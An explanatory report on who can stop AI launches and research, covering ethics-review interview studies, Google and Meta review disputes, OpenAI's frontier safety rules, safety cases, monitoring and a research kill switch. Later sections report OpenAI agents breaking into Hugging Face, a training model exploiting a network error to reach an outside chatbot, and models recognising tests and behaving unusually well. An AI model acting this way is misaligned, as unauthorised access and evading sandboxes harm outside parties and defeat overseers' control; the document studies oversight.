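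The FAA still relies on delegation, and in 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the agency had taken over after earlier problems. Boeing and FAA inspectors were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

This alternation could allow a comparison close to the one in Berg's mortgage study. The aircraft come from the same factories every week, but the inspector's employer changes. If Boeing's inspectors found fewer faults per aircraft, that would suggest they were more lenient, provided the company wasn't saving its best aircraft for the FAA's weeks.

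## Ethics, privacy and product reviewers in technology companies

Boeing's unit members can refuse to approve a design, and Congress has made it illegal to interfere with them. Few of the people who check AI products for unfairness and other harms have had that much power. Most could only give advice, which product teams were free to ignore. Much of what outsiders know about these reviewers comes from interviews, which are good evidence of how reviewers get on with product teams but don't reliably show whether the products became safer.

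### The people who agreed to talk

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at their companies or had made it a personal mission. Nearly all were team leaders or senior specialists at companies with more than 1,000 employees and sizeable offices in California. The industry usually calls this ethics work "responsible AI". In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, whom they found partly by asking each interviewee to recommend others. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues held 25 interviews and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars.

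Ali and colleagues had to contact more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers advised against it. It is hard to say which way this skews the results. Satisfied reviewers may not bother to reply, but the agreements probably keep some of the people with the worst experiences from talking.

Almost all the interviewees were reviewers or their allies. Only four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, so these studies would barely capture the views of product managers who found the reviewers slow or ill-informed.

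### Arriving late and asking nicely

Product teams often consulted Ali's interviewees after training a model and shortly before releasing it. By then, any serious change had to be rushed, if there was time for it at all. Interviewees who joined at the design stage had better experiences because their suggestions could still change the plan. One of them, whom the paper calls Gabriel, thought early contact would remove most of the teams' annoyance and wondered why they came to ethics review so late.

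Teams probably had little to gain by going to reviewers early. Senior leaders set the launch dates, product managers controlled the time and money for extra tests, and a reviewer could only add to the team's work. A team that doesn't have to pass the review loses nothing by leaving it until last. A senior research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that people would not use a review that was "a massive roadblock that adds no value".

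Reviewers therefore relied on persuasion. Kate, who had worked at several companies, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Dave found out who had the most influence on a team before presenting his results to it. Ayesha had to get answers from engineers without sending them too many messages. Morgan, a former engineer, said sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

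Reviewers' dependence on goodwill probably changes the advice they give. A reviewer who must stay welcome has a reason to censor herself, just as a team under review does when it expects a refusal. She can easily present a fix for a biased model as a product improvement. But several interviewees described cases where the right answer was not to use AI for the feature at all, which is hard to present as help with a launch. The interviews can't show how often reviewers withheld such advice.

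Reviewers who rely on persuasion also end up working with the wrong teams. Ali and colleagues found that reviewers worked most closely with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on indifferent or irritated ones, so a careless team could escape review by being unfriendly. Siva, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. But academics had publicly criticised algorithms in his part of the company for racial bias several times.

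Some product managers may not know that there is anyone to consult, and reviewers can't deter people who have never heard of them. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company, though this is a tiny sample.

Frequent reorganisations made all this harder, because reviewers whose influence depends on personal relationships can lose that influence each time. James, a doctoral student, had three bosses during a three-month internship.

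### Proving that a launch would do harm

The burden of proof usually lay with the reviewer. James's team, at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to show that harm linked to the platform would cost the company more than slowing the platform down. He didn't think he saw evidence that strong while he was there, and the company kept its priorities. Morton Thiokol's engineers faced a similar burden the night before the Challenger launch.

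Engineers also complained about unclear standards. When one reviewer recommended a tool that measures how well a model works for different groups of people, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and whether it was 80 or 85 per cent. Often there was no answer. The question was fair, because a team needs to know the standard to plan for it.

A few companies had made review compulsory. Teams completed an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee then had to approve any product that counted as a "sensitive use". Most interviewees who had worked under such a system liked it and said it caught problems that would otherwise have been missed. But they were a small minority of the interviewees, and the system made their own jobs easier. The teams under review might have complained about delays, as software developers do about approval boards.

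Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how to improve an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted employees, oversight committees, investors and board members all to have a veto, and wanted decisions to stop work to be final. The participants had chosen to attend an event on responsible AI, so their proposal is better evidence of what reviewers felt they lacked than of what would work. A veto that nobody can overrule would also leave no way to correct an overly suspicious official such as James Angleton, the former CIA counterintelligence chief.

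### Burnout and the fear of being an obstacle

Eleven of Rakova's 26 interviewees did their responsible AI work outside their official jobs. Some volunteers had trouble explaining it in their performance reviews. A few described stress, and some had left their organisations within about a year of the interviews. The study has no comparison group of colleagues in other roles, so it is unclear whether the work contributed to these departures.

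Sam, who had left a large company for a non-profit, told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to be loud about slowing work down. Dave resigned from a company where he had started the ethics work. If a problem surfaced close to a launch, he would have had to report it without any protection, and he thought that people in his position were often too junior to tell a team to stop. A veto alone might have made this worse, because he would have had no protection from the people he annoyed by using it. Interviewees thought the risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most willing to speak up.

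Later studies report the same strain. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes emotional and moral fatigue among people who keep raising fairness concerns in companies that prize speed. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found that many linked burnout to understaffing. Some employees avoided responsible AI work because other projects offered more resources.

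Deng and colleagues also found that studies since 2023 more often describe jobs dedicated to responsible AI, routine fairness tests and documentation that counts towards people's performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Algorithm review boards remained rare, and those that existed often lacked clear authority or resources.

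Some of the apparent progress may reflect a change in whom researchers interview. As companies create more specialist jobs, specialists become easier to find, and they are likely to work at better-organised companies. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the studies didn't focus on generative AI, so it is unclear how far they apply to frontier AI companies. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how its industry looks, though the findings are not flattering.

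*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is unusual in covering the people whose work is reviewed. The researchers sat in on governance and project meetings at one organisation and interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists. They had set out to improve the review tools, but decided that staff resistance to using them was the more pressing problem. The study is small, but it suggests a limit to compulsory review, because a data scientist who thinks an assessment is irrelevant to their model can fill in the form without looking for faults.

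### Google's research papers

Reviewers sometimes have plenty of power and use it to protect the company. In 2020 Google, which already checked research papers for trade secrets, added an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics". Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) lists topics including bias in Google's own services, China, Israel, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. Its reporters, Dave and Dastin, quote an internal page's explanation that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

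A senior Google manager told researchers writing about recommendation technology to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft had warned that such systems could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version said instead that they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The manager had also written that the researchers shouldn't hide from the real challenges, so Techzine's headline, *Google scientists told to portray AI only in a positive light*, goes too far. But Techzine also relays a report that Google made requests of this kind in at least three cases, which makes them harder to attribute to a single manager.

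The policy may have had a larger effect by deterring papers than by softening drafts. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before they pursued certain topics, such as the analysis of faces, and a scientist who expected months of argument could pick another subject. Comparing how often scientists at Google and at other companies published on the listed topics before and after June 2020 would give some idea of how much research the policy deterred.

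Reuters relied on eight current and former employees and on internal correspondence, and Google declined to comment for the article. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, had left that month after a dispute over one of her papers, and many of Ali's interviewees cited her departure as a warning. Angry employees may exaggerate, so the correspondence and the two versions of the recommendation paper are better evidence than their memories. At a staff meeting in February 2021, Google's research managers promised to simplify the process with a questionnaire, so that most papers would need no extra review.

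### The Bard risk assessment

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April the *New York Times* reported that two of Google's reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, the director of their group removed the recommendation against launching from their risk assessment and played down the risks.

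The director replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks to the document. She said Bard was an experiment, so reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead. She also told Bloomberg she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

Both sides had a reason to give a slanted account, since the reviewers had lost the argument and the director was defending her own conduct. The two versions of the document would settle most of the dispute, but Google has not published them. Even by the director's account, the reviewers had at most an advisory role. If the senior leaders saw only the edited assessment, they could approve the launch without knowing they were overriding anyone.

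A company could prevent this with little effort by keeping the reviewers' first draft, as the bank in Berg's study kept loan officers' first entries. It could attach that draft to whatever its managers send to their superiors, and let the managers add their corrections beside it.

Google later broke up the group. *Wired* reported in January 2024 that the group's director had left and that most of its members had moved to the company's trust and safety team. Google said the move would strengthen the work. In its *Responsible AI Progress Report* of February 2025, Google described a process in which staff test models and applications, and executives with expertise in responsible AI then assess the results and decide whether to launch them.

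### Meta replaces reviewers with a questionnaire

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a legal duty to review its products. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* traces this duty to the company's 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which followed a case about its handling of users' data. A 2019 settlement tightened the terms. Meta must now review every new or changed product for privacy risks before release and document its decisions.

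For years, people did almost all of Meta's privacy and societal risk assessments, and an update could not reach users until the reviewers had approved it, which gave them something close to a veto. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (May 2025), NPR revealed internal plans to automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

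Meta replied that it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, that it would automate only low-risk decisions, and that people would still handle novel and complex issues. It also said that products in the European Union would keep a separate process. But the documents NPR obtained covered sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. The documents and Meta's reply could be consistent, since most changes to a product for teenagers may be trivial. That depends on who decides that a change is low-risk, and Meta's system starts from the product team's own answers.

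Like the Swiss loan officers, Meta's teams have a reason to give reassuring answers, because a worrying one may delay them. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Another former employee, Katie Harbath, thought a company that wants both speed and quality needs to use more AI in its reviews, with people checking the system.

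Harbath's argument has merit. Reviewers who must approve every change to a button have less time for dangerous changes, and an automatic check treats friendly and unfriendly teams the same. In principle, it can also run on the first day of a project, which would prevent late reviews. Neither former employee could know how well the new system would work.

Random checks by people would show whether the questionnaires can be trusted, but the samples need to be fairly large. Suppose a company automates 900 of 1,000 assessments, and nine of the 900 miss a serious risk. If people re-examine 50 of the 900 at random, they have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the nine. If they re-examine 200, the chance rises to about 90 per cent, but the checks take up a good part of the time that automation saved.

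In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automated checks had reduced the need for manual reviews. The company has not published figures showing whether the automated decisions miss more risks than the human ones did.

### Inside the product team or outside it

A company that keeps human reviewers can put them in a central office or assign each one to a product team. None of these studies compared the two arrangements directly, so the evidence for either is indirect.

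The best argument for putting reviewers inside product teams is that they hear about a design while it is still easy to change. At the pharmacy company, an embedded reviewer would know in November which 400 questions the team had chosen for its test and which awkward ones it had left out. Rakova's interviewees said that jobs inside product groups were one thing that helped their work. Siva, the director who had never consulted the fairness team, argued that a small central team can't keep auditing everything a large company makes.

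The best argument for a central office is that product managers don't control its reviewers' pay and promotion. Staff inside product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers. A reviewer whose career depends on those numbers has much the same incentives as the people she is checking. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem, but the mortgage risk managers in Berg's study did not.

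A central office is still part of the company. Metcalf's interviewees debated whether ethics staff should report to a technical executive or to someone who deals with the outside world, such as the chief executive or the chief lawyer. One said that as companies mature, responsibility for ethics moves towards boards and lawyers, who care about the company's exposure to risk. Google's review of sensitive topics was independent of the scientists but not of the company's concern for its reputation.

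Whether an embedded or a central reviewer raises more faults depends on how many she learns of and how often she is willing to act on them. In an invented example, product teams create 100 serious faults a year. An embedded reviewer learns of 90 but raises only 60 per cent of them, or 54, because she has to work with the team afterwards. A central reviewer learns of only 50 but raises 95 per cent of them, or about 48. If pressure from the product manager cut the embedded reviewer's share to 50 per cent, she would raise 45, fewer than the central reviewer.

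Together, an embedded reviewer and a central reviewer would raise about 76 of the 100 faults, provided the central reviewer investigates independently and is as likely to find the faults her colleague let pass as any others. If she relies on her colleague's reports, she will miss most of the faults he or she let pass. The central office therefore needs the raw test results, and it should set the embedded reviewers' pay. It should also give the final decision on a risky launch to someone who did not help design the product, since a reviewer who has spent six months improving an assistant will probably want it released.

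## Who can stop a model at frontier AI companies

Most of the AI reviewers in these studies of technology companies could only advise product teams. Frontier AI companies have published more formal rules about what must happen before they release a model that could cause mass harm, and sometimes before they train it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three early sets of rules. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were too weak. But Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who decided whether those conditions were met.

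OpenAI's rules are detailed enough to show how a model moves from its first tests to its release. They also include some recent controls on research, where the reviewer may have more power than at release. Other companies may divide these powers differently, so OpenAI is an example that may not be typical.

### From test results to a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, recommends whether to release a model, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board of directors oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

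OpenAI's rules cover three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. For biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, and Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI designed the rules for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so most everyday product faults fall outside them.

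Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the advisory group a report on what the model can do. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a report on safeguards. This report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent each one, how well those measures work and how much risk remains.

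OpenAI's advisory group recommends release only if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, so the burden of proof is on the team being overseen until the group makes its recommendation. The chief executive can then accept the remaining risk and release the model against the group's advice. Leaders can also decide without the group's participation, so that it can't "filibuster" a launch by taking too long. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards, but its leaders have the final say on what counts as sufficient.

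On paper, OpenAI's board has a veto, but the rules don't require its committee to approve each release beforehand. The committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports from the company's leaders, the same people whose decisions it checks. If it learns of a serious disagreement only after a launch, it can order the company to withdraw the model from its own service. That would do little good if OpenAI had published the model's weights, because anyone with suitable computers could still run it.

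### How much authority the advisory group has

The company's leaders appoint the advisory group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and the leaders decide whether to reappoint them. A member who objects to a profitable launch may therefore need the chief executive's goodwill to be reappointed. But short terms make it less likely that a reviewer will spend twenty years defending old judgments, as Angleton did at the CIA.

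OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This should reduce unnecessary blocks, because a group worried about one feature can suggest removing it instead of stopping the whole launch. But a group that always looks for the least disruptive answer may find it harder to say that no version of a product is safe enough.

The group has more authority over the evidence than over the launch. It approves the descriptions of how a model might cause severe harm and decides, in doubtful cases, whether the rules cover a model. It can also seek an independent expert's opinion on the evidence. If leaders usually lack the time to examine this evidence, the group may have considerable real authority, for the reason Aghion and Tirole gave.

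A leader who wants to ignore the group also has to consider the rest of the staff, who could find out that the company had launched a model against the group's advice. OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. Outsiders are less likely to find out. For major launches, the company promises to publish its reasons for releasing the model, but it doesn't expressly promise to disclose that the group disagreed.

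OpenAI may also relax the group's standard if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The argument for this clause is that a strict safeguard achieves little if the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. The drawback is that a team struggling to meet the standard has a reason to look for a competitor with weaker safeguards.

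In a 2023 update on its safety commitments, OpenAI described an arrangement closer to a true veto. It said that it and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. The board had no say in whether to train a model.

### What the 2026 framework changed

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) called the earlier rules the foundation of its approach when it announced the framework. The framework refers readers to those earlier rules for how deployment decisions are made and who makes them, so the chief executive kept the final say.

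The newer rules are more specific about what a decision must be based on. They set a lower threshold for the harms they cover, which include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. The company must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion, so that a reviewer has something definite to check later.

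OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat the model as harmless. For the risk that people lose control of a model, though, most of the danger levels are still exploratory, so someone who objects to a launch on those grounds has a less settled standard to cite than someone who objects because of biological weapons.

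Neither set of rules covers all internal use. The 2025 rules cover an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that only OpenAI's staff will use if it is substantially more capable than existing systems. They also require OpenAI to halt development of any model that reaches a Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The 2026 framework mainly concerns models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might bypass the people or systems overseeing it.

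OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a process that starts earlier, with safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This gives reviewers a chance to object before customers are waiting for the product. But referring the results to the Safety Advisory Group appears to be optional, and the value of the extra reviews will depend on whether reviewers can refuse to let a model advance.

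### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its new monitoring. Automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

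If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

How well this temporary hold works depends heavily on whether staff must show that a job is safe to keep it running or show that it is dangerous to pause it. Suppose there are 100 such alerts a year, two of them real, and staff can clear nine in ten of the false ones within half an hour and never clear a real one by mistake. If every job not cleared by then is paused, staff will pause about ten harmless jobs and both dangerous ones. If they had to prove danger before pausing a job, and could do so within half an hour only half the time, one of the two dangerous jobs would keep running.

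One of the three teams that respond to an alert is the research team, which has a reason to call the alert false because it wants its results. The August account doesn't cover what happens if the research team thinks an alert is false and the safety team disagrees. The rule is much stronger if any one of the three teams can insist on a pause than if they must all agree.

The monitoring at first focused on the work OpenAI considered riskiest. By August the company required it whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model used tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. For a more advanced model, Astra, it required monitoring of all tool use. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored. That is a substantial amount, and teams under pressure to produce results may look for exceptions.

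Someone also has to be able to carry out a decision to pause. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once somebody revokes that permission, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests are denied, so breaking the system does not let the model keep producing output.

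After a stop, the research team's program may keep running, but it can't get any more output from the model. OpenAI put the check on requests for output because research programs differ widely and change often, but all of them have to request output in much the same way. This makes a stop hard for the overseen team to evade, though it doesn't determine who should have the right to order one.

### A safety case before the job starts

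Raj says every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also be linked to an approved safety case. Control Room supports this requirement, which could matter more than the stop button. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

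Safety reviewers usually get involved shortly before launch, but when this requirement applies to research, researchers need an approved safety case before the model produces anything. An approver who can refuse the safety case can veto the experiment, a power the Safety Advisory Group does not have over releases.

The strength of this veto depends on who the approver is. Raj's report doesn't identify the approver or specify whether a research leader can overrule a refusal. If the head of the research group approves the group's own safety cases, the requirement mainly makes people write down their reasoning, whereas approval by an independent safety office resembles the Navy's certification of submarines.

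The number of jobs that one safety case can cover also matters. Writing a new argument for each of a thousand similar experiments would waste time and probably lead to copied paragraphs that nobody reads. But when a safety case is broad, researchers are tempted to describe an unusual experiment as routine, much as the Swiss loan officers gave optimistic answers to the questions where credit officers rarely changed them. The company could check for this by choosing some jobs at random and comparing the agents' actions with the safety case on file.

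The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on what such arguments should contain cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. The guidelines recommend isolating agents from outside systems, monitoring them live and keeping records that nobody can alter. They also suggest limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, since a model that knows this may behave unusually well. A run that exceeds the limit would be blocked.

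OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. An approved OpenAI safety case may therefore offer much less assurance than one for an aircraft. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the September plan would be enough, but thought fully implementing it would be a very large improvement on current practice.

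The requirement may change which experiments researchers propose. A researcher who expects weeks of argument over an agent might study a simpler model, or design the experiment so that it doesn't count as agentic. Some of these changes would make research safer, but the rule could also discourage useful safety work, because finding holes in a security system may require letting a capable model attack it. OpenAI's guidelines recommend this kind of test, subject to a safety analysis. In August the company was moving safety and alignment experiments to its more secure systems ahead of other work, which should reduce the problem.

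CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published figures on how often it stops jobs or how many of those stops are false alarms. Figures on safety cases would also help, especially on how many researchers revised or withdrew before anyone rejected them.

| Decision at OpenAI | Who decides | What kind of power this is |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a doubtful case falls under the 2025 rules | Safety Advisory Group | Final decision on coverage |
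| Whether to release a model | Chief executive or delegate, after the group's recommendation | Advisory review by the group; the board can reverse the decision |
| Whether a model moves to the next stage | A safety review, which may involve the group | A veto if the reviewers can refuse and leaders can't overrule them |
| Whether an agent experiment may start | The approver of its safety case, whom OpenAI's published rules for release don't identify | A veto, unless the research team approves its own case |
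| Whether a job continues after a top-priority alert | Safety, security and research teams | Temporary hold, with the burden of proof on showing a false alarm |

### What an auditor or a second board would add

The board committee relies on the company's leaders for information, which is its main weakness. The internal audit function that Schuett proposed would give it another source. Auditors could check whether the Safety Advisory Group received every test result, and tell the board how often leaders had rejected the group's advice. They could also check research by comparing Control Room's records with the approved safety cases.

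An auditor would not stop a launch and could not make up for poor science. If nobody knows how to measure whether a model is deceiving its testers, an auditor can confirm that staff followed the agreed procedure and still have little idea whether the model is safe.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposed a separate board for internal use. At OpenAI, such a board would let someone outside the research team decide whether a model can be used inside the company before that use begins. The board would also need authority over the conditions of use, because a model that is safe for editing documents may be dangerous with access to the company's security systems. It would have to work quickly, or staff would have a strong incentive to call each new model a minor update to avoid review.

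ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will let four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models and safeguards, with access to some of the material its own researchers use. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice.

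These assessors can publish what they find, but the agreements as reported give them no power to stop a model. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can't publish anything it learns only by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

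That last condition could keep an employee's warning out of the report, although Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued they fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic, which had promised evaluators the same access as employees. Even limited access should make it harder for leaders to overrule a safety team without outsiders finding out.

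OpenAI has also proposed limits that would apply to its competitors. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether a company can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI argued that common standards would let companies be careful without losing ground to rivals. Such standards would make an internal veto easier to use, but each company would still need someone willing to conclude that its own monitoring was inadequate.

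### What the law requires

The new laws affect an internal veto mostly by making companies write down their procedures and follow them. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies are expected to describe how they assess and reduce the most serious risks. In an outline based on the code, METR (2025) includes sections on adequate resources, a healthy risk culture, readiness for serious incidents and record keeping. An underfunded safety office may be unable to examine the models it could block, so the section on resources could matter as much as the veto itself.

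To comply with the EU code, OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year and publishes material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. It presents those changes to the board's safety committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, who oversee these risks for EU purposes. If it finds that it has broken its own rules under the code, it must draw up a plan to correct this. These requirements still allow a company's chief executive to overrule every reviewer.

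California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The Act lets each company choose who makes that decision.

The Act may do more for reviewers by protecting them when they report a danger. It forbids retaliation against employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and pass them regularly to officers and directors. If the chief executive rejected an advisory group member's objection, that member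 would then have a protected way to reach the board. An engineer on the team under review may not count as one of these employees, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower protections.

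## Releases and training runs held back at AI companies

Rules about who can block a model's release matter most when the launch date is close and the reviewers have doubts. For years, the public heard about such cases mainly from former employees and directors, who thought that companies had rushed or bypassed their reviewers. In 2026 companies began to announce delays themselves, so there are now more cases to study, but the company is the main source of information about most of them.

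### Rushed and bypassed reviews, 2022–2025

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some Bing search users in India before the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board had reviewed the test. Former OpenAI directors said they heard about it from an employee rather than from the company's leaders. When a former OpenAI researcher described the test to the *New York Times* in 2024, Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4. Microsoft then confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version, and said the safety board had approved the tests afterwards.

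Microsoft said the tests were small. But a board can't veto a launch it doesn't know about, and approving a product after launch doesn't protect the people who have already used it.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. According to the newspaper's sources, the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. A member of the testing team said the tests had met the company's requirements, but that the company was rethinking how it ran them.

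The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had days to run tests that had once taken months. OpenAI said automation had made its tests faster and that it was confident in its methods.

Both sides could be right, because some faults take much longer to find than others. Software can put 10,000 known dangerous questions to a model overnight. But suppose a subtler fault takes people 20 days to find on average, and is equally likely to turn up on any day of testing. A week of testing has about a 30 per cent chance of finding it, and two months has about a 95 per cent chance. If the launch date determines how long the reviewers can test, the product team has considerable control over what the reviewers find, even if the reviewers have a veto.

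### OpenAI's two training pauses

The table lists the main delays that OpenAI and Anthropic made public in 2026.

| Month | What the company held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's public release of Mythos Preview | Selected organisations got access |
| July | OpenAI's internal use of a model trained for long tasks | Limited access returned after new tests and monitoring |
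| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Training resumed after two weeks |
| August | Some of Anthropic's security tests and training environments | The riskier environments stayed paused for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed after 11 days, without internet access |
| September | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
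| November | Anthropic's training of its next frontier model | Anthropic moved the start to January |

OpenAI paused some research and training in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then decided job by job what else could resume. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behavior, and restarted the large run on 28 August.

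OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it concluded from preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it acted without waiting for proof.

OpenAI's decision to pause some frontier AI training seems to have come from senior leadership. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that chief executive Sam Altman presented it as keeping a commitment to step in when the models' abilities outpaced the safety work. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group or whether any research team objected. We can therefore learn from the pause what worried leaders will do, but much less about whether a safety office could have stopped the training without them.

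OpenAI said the new controls had brought "great cost" and delays to its research, but it gave no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes experts' estimate that the computing needed just to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Two weeks of lost training may well have cost more. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, although it said in its announcement that the incident had made the work more urgent.

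The September pause began after a model in training exploited an error in OpenAI's network settings and reached a chatbot outside the company. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November account, the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI told the Associated Press (2026) that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the company to judge its own confidence. When training resumed on 1 October, the models had no internet access. This was the main change, and it was specific enough to check.

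OpenAI says an automated monitor detected the September incident, according to the Russian outlet The Insider. A researcher who knows that reporting a minor breach may stop every colleague's work for 11 days has a reason to keep quiet. An automated alert doesn't depend on a researcher's willingness to report, though people still have to decide how serious the alert is.

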